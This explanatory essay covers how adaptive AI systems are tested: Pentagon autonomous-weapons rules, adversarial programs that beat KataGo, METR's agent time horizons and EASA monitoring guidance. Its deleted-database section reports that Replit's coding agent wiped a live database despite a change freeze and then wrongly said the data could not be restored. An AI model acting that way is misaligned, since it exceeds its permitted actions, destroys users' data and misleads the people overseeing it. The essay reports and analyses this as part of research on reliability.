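The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, first issued in 2012), requires testing to give sufficient confidence that weapons will work as expected in realistic environments against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It applies to weapons that select targets themselves and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

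The directive's definition of failure covers software errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". But the directive is mainly concerned with unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. If jamming sends a shell into an empty field, that counts as a failure, but the safeguards are mainly meant to keep shells from hitting villages or friendly troops.

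Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. In a war like Ukraine's, expected countermeasures can change within weeks.

That clause covers modified versions of a weapon, so it does not clearly apply when the enemy changes its methods and the weapon stays the same. Another provision fills part of the gap by requiring the military to monitor whether changes in the environment call for more testing. Before fielding, reviewers must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

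The directive also requires a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area to stop or get further input from an operator. Jamming may cut off contact with the operator, leaving stopping as the only option. Stopping is a better default for a drone than for a robotaxi in traffic because a drone that stops its attack usually blocks nobody, though the attacker loses the drone.

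Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. A drone able to choose its own targets can count as semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only what an operator has selected. Commanders need specific approval to use it in any other way. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing.

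On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on September 3. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a Korean newspaper report, found that no new version was public by late September, and none is known as of early December. The same report says American and Russian diplomats rewrote the draft text at the last minute during September talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Anonymous participants said the rewrite removed a clause that AI weapons should operate in a "predictable and reliable" way.

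### Why the Pentagon does not expect to test everything

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that opaque software and AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". Good results in two scenarios are weak evidence of how a system will perform in a third, even one that seems to fall between them.

The guidebook lists other obstacles. Requirements are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. If they don't specify precisely what a drone should do in a village, for example, testers cannot count how often it does the wrong thing there. Realistic data are scarce. Without an operator in continuous control, the system has to observe, decide and act by itself across many environments and missions. Responsibility for safety also shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

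It recommends continuing to test as the system changes, with methods including simulation, adversarial testing, runtime monitoring and testing after the military has accepted a system. It does not specify how much evidence is enough to give soldiers a weapon. Those who want faster fielding disagree on this with those who want more testing first.

### Fast updates or thorough validation

The June memorandum calls for removing barriers to rapid deployment while keeping AI reliable and controllable, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since pushed for speed, and in September he set up Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's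 *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

The best argument for this approach is that evidence about an adapting enemy goes out of date. A year-long test may establish precisely how a drone performs against last year's jammers, but the delay endangers soldiers who face enemy drones in the meantime. A Hegseth memo on counter-drone systems therefore tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An Australian Army Research Centre study that draws on Ukraine's experience concludes that countries with faster innovation cycles will be best placed to keep an advantage.

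RUSI reports that Russian air defences also need continual upgrades to meet new threats and new jamming, so scientists and technicians are an ongoing part of how they operate. A weapon that cannot change between reviews has difficulty matching an opponent that updates all the time.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the risks to American troops and allies from a rapid update of the directive, and asked what would reduce those risks if the Pentagon compressed testing. Senator Gallego's office (2026) lists questions about friendly fire and about whether adversaries might deliberately cause or exploit incidents, for example to turn allies against hosting American bases. I think this is the strongest argument for validating first, because an enemy that looks for ways to make a drone miss may also find ways to make it hit the wrong people.

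Combat use is also a poor way to discover rare but disastrous faults. A falling hit rate shows up within weeks, but a fault that causes one friendly-fire attack in 10,000 flights may not, and the first evidence could be the death of a crew, as with the Patriots in 2003. Soldiers may also give up on a bad weapon quickly. LaPlante said of troops in combat that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside".

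A simple model shows what each side stands to gain. Suppose that a drone's hit rate starts at 60 per cent and halves every two months as the enemy adapts, and that each update restores it fully. If H is the halving time and T the time between updates, the average hit rate is

60% × (1 − 2^(−T/H)) × H / (T × ln 2)

Suppose also that each quickly tested update has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a fault that makes the drone attack the wrong target. All of these figures are invented.

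| Time between updates | Average hit rate | Chance of at least one such fault in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 22% |
| 3 months | 37% | 8% |
| 6 months | 25% | 4% |
| 12 months | 14% | 2% |

Slower updates make the drone less useful and somewhat safer. If three months of testing caught nine faults in ten, the yearly risk with updates every three months would fall from 8 to 0.8 per cent, but the average hit rate would still be 37 per cent, compared with 51 per cent with monthly updates. Whether slower updates are worthwhile depends on how much damage a fault can do. Frequent updates look attractive for a small drone that a soldier aims at a particular vehicle, because the damage is limited. But a 22 per cent yearly risk of a serious fault would be indefensible for a missile battery that can shoot down an airliner.

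The two camps might agree on separating code that can change from code that must stay fixed. The directive requires testers to check, with automated tools where feasible, that changes have not degraded critical safety features, and the guidebook includes methods for isolating critical code from the rest. Engineers could then update navigation every week without changing the rules that limit where and when a drone operates.

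Target recognition is harder to separate because the same model has to spot a newly camouflaged tank and reject a friendly truck, and retraining it for the first task can worsen the second. Engineers could test every new version overnight on a fixed set of images of friendly and civilian vehicles. If a version makes no errors on 3,000 independent images, the rule of three puts its error rate below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for vehicles and conditions like those in the set.

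## Superhuman Go programs beaten by unusual play

Guided shells lost accuracy in Ukraine while jamming, targets and tactics may all have been changing, which made the cause hard to isolate. The board game Go allows a cleaner test because its rules and board stay the same from game to game. In 2022 researchers trained a program to find play that KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, handles badly. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo but could lose to a novice.

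### How KataGo learned

David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and it became the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations, using the network to choose and evaluate them. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

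KataGo learned by self-play, in which copies of the program play each other and training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search preferred and who won. The resulting program is very strong by ordinary measures. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which Shin, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone head start and a time advantage to make the chances roughly equal. He won two of the three games.

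Self-play has a weakness as a form of validation, because both sides share the same misjudgements. If the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe, the copy on the other side makes the same mistake and does not attack the group, so the group survives and the result seems to confirm the rating. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) looks for this effect in two small games whose perfect play is known, by counting positions that a player should have lost but went on to win in self-play.

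Self-play mainly tests KataGo in positions that copies of it steer towards. Matches against people and other programs widen the range of tested positions somewhat, but those opponents also try to play well, and none had trained specifically to find KataGo's mistakes.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program's average strength is its chance of winning averaged over the opponents it meets, just as a fleet's crash rate averages over road conditions. Its worst-case strength is its lowest chance of winning against any possible opponent. Suppose a program beats ordinary opponents 99.9 per cent of the time and one particular attacker 3 per cent of the time. Its average falls by about a thousandth of a percentage point if it meets the attacker once in 100,000 games, but falls to 3 per cent if it plays only the attacker.

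Match results and ratings measure a Go program's average strength, not its worst case. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, and real training reaches only a tiny fraction of them. Nobody can calculate a program's worst-case strength exactly. An attacker that wins shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but failing to find such an attacker does not prove that none exists.

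### Training an attacker against one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by adapting KataGo's own training method. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's weights. The attacker started from random play, so the team first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo, then with stronger versions and more search as its win rate rose.

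A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by leading KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. KataGo lost almost every game, even though its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5 per cent. The attack worked only against KataGo with little or no search, and it needed 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The team stopped it completely with a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early.

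They then repeated the training against the patched program. Training the new attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It found a different weakness, which the unpatched KataGo also had. The table gives its results against the unpatched version, with the attacker using 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
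| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

### A ring of stones that KataGo rates as safe

In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Even someone who has played for a few months might see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside.

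In one game the team analysed, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker began its trap at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin.

Wu hypothesises that information passes through the network much as if it were travelling around the ring, and that the network cannot detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested how much the ring mattered by changing the colour of one stone to break it. The best moves and the winner stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

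KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and often corrected the estimate only one move before the capture. In samples of lost games, its last chance to save the ring came on average six to eight moves before the capture. KataGo therefore failed the warning-time condition, because it detected the threat too late to respond. Its only warning signal was the win estimate, which came from the same network that misjudged the ring, much as Tesla's degradation detector relies on the cameras it checks. A separate detector of unfamiliar positions might have helped.

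Apart from the ring positions, the experiment stayed within KataGo's normal conditions. The program received an exact description of the board, with no equivalent of fog or jamming. The attacker made only legal moves, and the games used rules on which KataGo had trained. The ring positions were also legal but very uncommon in normal play, and the attacker made them occur regularly by steering games toward them.

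KataGo had been public for three years by then, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. The team learned of the weakness only after training the attacker, and nobody else was known to have exploited it consistently.

### Amateurs on both sides of the board

A Go novice on the team beat the attacker by 36.5 points as black and 65.5 points as white. The attacker also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Novices therefore beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else. The three can't be ranked on a single scale of strength because the attacker's skill is almost entirely in exploiting one mistake KataGo makes.

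People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on the same server. That program was the strongest there at the time and had no connection to the team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

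Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Other people have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

### Retraining against a known attack

From mid-December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had selected by hand. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of its 400 games against a retrained KataGo at 1,600 visits. By the rule of three, its true win rate was below about 0.75 per cent. But after further training against the retrained networks, an updated version of the attacker won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

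Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Hand-picked positions.** They attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on ring positions for a year or more. These networks defended well against the original attacker.
- **Repeated rounds.** They alternately trained an attacker and a defender nine times. With at least 16 visits per move, each defender usually beat all the attackers it had trained against.
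- **A different network.** They trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of the usual convolutional network, which builds up its view from small neighbourhoods. The original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

They then trained new attackers against each defence. The last column compares the attacker's total training computation with the defender's.

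| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate (KataGo-style visits per move) | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the final round | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
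| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The transformer's figure of 467 per cent is high mostly because little computing went into that program, so it is weak evidence that the defence worked. The attacker was also adapted from the original attacker, and adapting it took less computation than training the transformer.

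The new attackers changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, which made the ring attack no harder for a human to defend against. In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from capturing back, and a group the attacker had lost comes back to life.

The nine-round defence improved KataGo's results against known attackers but weakened its ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66 per cent of its games against the retrained program when both used 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

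Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that does not depend on computing budgets. A program is not "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill would consistently do substantially better when choosing the move at the points where an observer knows the program will go wrong. All the defended programs failed this test, since an amateur can answer the attacks correctly virtually every time.

### Whether current programs resist

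No Go program is known to resist newly trained attackers, but the newest network Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed since.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Go network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It was stronger in ordinary play than a purely convolutional network with the same number of layers, and it reduced the original attack's estimated success from 70 to 24 per cent. But the estimate rests on 24 recorded games, so it measures resistance only to a known attack. The original attacker's success against KataGo had also dropped to zero before further training of the attacker revived it.

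KataGo has since adopted transformers. Support for training them was still experimental in May 2026, according to KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). The new networks came out that summer, and *Transformers are here*, a post by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play significantly better and misread complicated fights less often. This is evidence of average strength, but as of early December 2026 there is no known published test of these networks against a newly trained attacker.

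### Does more search solve the problem?

With unlimited search, a program would foresee every capture, and more search also helps at realistic levels. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had chosen a move that lost its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. In the nine-round experiment, the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent when its opponent searched eight times as much.

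But attackers can also train against a KataGo that searches more. Those trained this way set longer traps, in which KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came 8.4 moves before it instead of 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

Search also takes a lot of computation. Increasing the number of visits about 2,400 times, from 4,096 to 10 million, reduced the original attacker's win rate only from 97 to 72 per cent. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. A program that has to act within seconds, such as one that drives a car, could not use this remedy to the same extent.

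### Does the result apply beyond Go?

Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but there is some evidence that self-play has similar problems elsewhere. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play programs were brittle in seven environments, including several forms of poker, and did not recover with extended training. In those experiments, however, the attacker changed the conditions of the game by removing some of the program's legal moves, which is more like a component failing than like the ring attack.

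Other kinds of learned software have also been repaired against one attack and then beaten by another. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the program cut the original attack's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weakness. *Position* (2025) describes a similar cycle in research on defending machine-learning models, where each defence counters particular attacks and usually gives little protection against others.

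Go programs should be easier to defend than most applications, because an attacker can only place stones or pass and the program is already far better than any human. A robotaxi must handle a much wider range of inputs with a smaller margin of skill over humans, although hazards such as floods are not chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

Training methods that do not rely on one opponent may do better. A program can play against a varied population of opponents, or use methods that aim directly for a strategy nobody can exploit. Programs using the second approach have beaten professionals at poker. Neither approach has produced a Go program known to withstand these attacks. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating a program while attackers are still learning to beat it, because their own attackers had the advantage of training against a copy that did not change.

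Many real attackers would have the same advantage, because anyone who can run a copy of a program can test it in private for as long as they like. They may not need a copy of the program they want to beat. Pelrine learned the ring attack from games against KataGo and used it to beat Leela Zero, a separately trained program.

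## Language-model agents on tasks longer than their tests

The programs that beat KataGo had to search for positions it misjudges, but a language-model agent needs no opponent to end up outside the conditions it was validated for. This can happen when someone gives it a longer job than any in its tests. In these agents, a large language model (a neural network trained mainly on text) runs commands on a computer, reads the results and chooses the next step until it judges the job done. The agents fail often and their tests are easy to repeat, so researchers can measure directly how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

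### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead. It then launches six independent runs of the agent on each task, and people review any runs in which the agent may have obtained the score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

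S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR's time horizons measure the length of a task by how long it takes people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unattended for four hours. The horizon also does not apply to all four-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

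Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, had been doubling about every seven months, and that the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter. METR (2026) cautions that the two horizons are not independent, because both come from the same fitted curve. The curve has only two parameters, so an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80 per cent horizon.

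### Are the tests still long enough?

METR can measure an agent's time horizon only if its test suite includes tasks that the agent fails. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite "nearly saturated". In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's 95 per cent interval for that model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

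On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new suite includes much longer tasks, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

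The longer tasks can now measure what this year's models can do, but probably not for much longer. At the pace models have been improving, a suite with tasks four times as long would remain useful for about seven more months, and someone has to spend weeks on each new task to find out how long it takes a person. Where METR estimates that time instead, the uncertainty in the estimate carries over to the time horizons it reports for models.

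Adding longer tasks to a test does not by itself show that an agent is highly reliable. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete 300 varied tasks of one length without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate at that length is below 1 per cent. METR publishes no estimate of the task length at which agents succeed 99 per cent of the time, partly because a few broken tasks could change the result.

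### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. He assumed a constant hazard rate per minute of human task time. The survival function is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The formula follows if a long task is a chain of subtasks, the agent has to get all of them right, and the failures are independent. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success.

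Take an agent with a half-life of four hours. On a one-hour task its chance is 2^(−1/4), or about 84 per cent. A 16-hour task consists of four stretches of four hours, each with a chance of one half, so the agent completes it only 6 per cent of the time. To find the longest task it completes with probability p, turn the formula round:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For 99 per cent reliability, this gives 240 minutes × 0.0145, or about three and a half minutes. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours is therefore reliable enough for many jobs only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

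Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. It predicts that a model's 80 per cent horizon will be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noise.

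### Repaired errors, accumulating errors and mixed tasks

If an agent notices and repairs its mistakes, a wrong step no longer ends the attempt, and success on long tasks falls more slowly than the formula predicts. METR's human testers showed this slower decline. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, from which the formula predicts about 0.4 per cent success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the graph mixes people of different ability.

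The benefit of repair depends on how many errors the checks catch. Suppose a person checks the four-hour agent's work after each hour of a 16-hour task, and the agent redoes any hour that went wrong. If the checks catch every error, the agent always finishes correctly, after about 19 hours' worth of work. If they miss one bad hour in ten, the chance of a correct result is 74 per cent, and if they miss half, it is 24 per cent. METR deliberately chooses tasks that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so the real benefit may be smaller.

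Errors can also accumulate, as the Patriot's timing error did, and the hazard rate then rises. An agent that misreads a file early may build hours of work on the mistake. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate of later steps in models that answer without a reasoning stage. Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on, stayed relatively stable at turn 100. Restarting an agent helps less than restarting the Patriot did, because it clears the text the agent has been working from but leaves any faulty code it has saved to disk.

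The third possibility is that tasks of the same length differ in kind. METR found that GPT-5, which had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an even chance of success, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks. A user who has watched an agent complete a particular job several times can therefore trust it on that job far more than a 50 per cent success rate suggests, but those successes don't justify the same trust on a different job of the same length.

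### From a constant rate to a falling one, and back to doubt

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate by fitting a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter κ for the direction of the hazard:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and this is Ord's formula. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the assumption of a constant rate.

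The three curves differ most where data is scarce. The table applies them to the agent with a four-hour horizon, using β = 1 and κ = 0.6, which are close to published estimates.

| Curve | Success at 1 hour | Success at 16 hours | Longest task with 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 6% | 3.5 minutes |
| METR's curve | 80% | 20% | 2.4 minutes |
| Weibull | 74% | 20% | 12 seconds |

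METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, so whether the estimated time horizon at 99 per cent success is minutes or seconds depends on which curve is used. Ord concluded that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed in November that the curves cannot support the claim of a falling hazard. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Success falls from 100 to 73 per cent over the first hour of length, but only from 36 to 25 per cent between 8 and 16 hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but it appears to fall by a factor of seven because almost all the successes at longer lengths come from easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

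METR's repeated runs make it possible to avoid this problem. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a four-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of an eight-hour task succeeds. If the hazard falls during a task, the second half of the long run is easier than a fresh start, so the single task that is as likely to succeed as both four-hour runs together is longer than eight hours. If the hazard rises, that task is shorter than eight hours. The comparison works even when some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

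Zhao found no model with a falling hazard in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older data, the matching length was reliably less than double, which suggests a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear, and none of the ten strongest models showed a rise when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

Even the older result has two possible explanations. Errors may compound within a task, or the difficulty of tasks for agents may grow faster than the time people need to complete them. Zhao's test also assumes that a four-hour task is like the first half of an eight-hour one, but METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Stopping agents at several points in the same task, with repeated runs for each point, would distinguish the two explanations.

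The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. An agent can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

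### Success by type of work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed real work tasks that the company's researchers gave them. In October, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In March the rates were 23 and 13 per cent.

Success fell much more slowly with task length than a single half-life predicts. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, so the formula gives 0.46², or 21 per cent, for October and 5 per cent for March. Researchers may hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it, which would flatten the decline. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may reflect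 changes in which tasks people delegate.

The type of work matters more than these differences in length. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those for launching them, and 25 per cent of those for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Length alone is unlikely to explain the spread. In OpenAI's October figures, doubling a task's length cut the success rate by about a quarter, so the serving-code tasks would have to be nearly 20 times as long as the monitoring tasks to account for the gap.

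Differences in feedback may be part of the reason. An agent monitoring a training run can compare a stream of numbers with expected values. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle in "messier" environments that lacked clear feedback or required them to seek out information. A single time horizon for an agent hides such differences, much as a single noise limit hid the differences among the six scenarios in which the driving model was tested.

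Agents are also reliable only on much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's test suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 to 41 times longer. The comparison is not quite fair to METR, because its human testers come to each task without context, while a company's own staff know the code and work faster. Still, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

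According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Counting tasks as finished without checking for such mistakes would overstate how long agents work before failing.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database about a week after he began building an application with it. The agent deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

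Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating the development database from the live one. Like a map limit on a robotaxi, this separation does not depend on the agent understanding or obeying an instruction.

Lemkin could not have learned from an agent's time horizon that it might wipe his database. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes Kwa and colleagues' list of differences between their tasks and real ones, one of which is that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes. In a test, a run that gives up and a run that wipes a database both count as one failure. Two agents with the same horizon could therefore do very different amounts of damage when they fail.

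Heavy use makes even rare mistakes frequent. According to Infobae, by October 2026 each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, or about 46 hours. If an agent made one destructive mistake in 10,000 hours (an invented rate), one researcher would see a mistake about every seven months, and a department of a hundred would see one every two days. Better models can lower that rate, while backups and restricted access limit the damage from each mistake, including kinds that no test has covered.

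## Monitoring the envelope of a camera-guided landing system

Software can check a database permission before every command. Aviation engineers try to make as many of a system's limits as possible checkable in the same way, by writing them as altitudes, speeds and angles that an aircraft already measures in flight. In one camera-guided landing design, a neural network looks for people on the landing pad, and in another, a network finds the runway so that software can work out the aircraft's position. Altitude is easy to check in both, but no instrument measures whether the network can handle a particular picture.

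### EASA's guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on AI, a guidance document, in March 2024. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on November 10, 2025, and released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on June 3, 2026 (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the 2025 proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to extend the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

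EASA grades AI by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. The second issue of its guidance covered Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) announced a proposed third issue that adds Level 3, including operations where the person is remote or absent.

EASA's guidance distinguishes the operational domain (OD), which covers the whole system, such as the aircraft, from the operational design domain (ODD), which covers only the learned component inside it. EASA therefore uses "ODD" more narrowly than car makers do. The ODD includes the range of each parameter, how the values are distributed within that range, and any dependence between parameters, such as a maximum acceptable speed that can depend on altitude.

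Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) quote the monitoring objectives from the 2024 issue in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. Under these objectives, designers should enable the system to check the range and distribution of its inputs, and to check that its outputs stay within set limits of performance and confidence. They should also make sure users learn of unsafe conditions in time to act.

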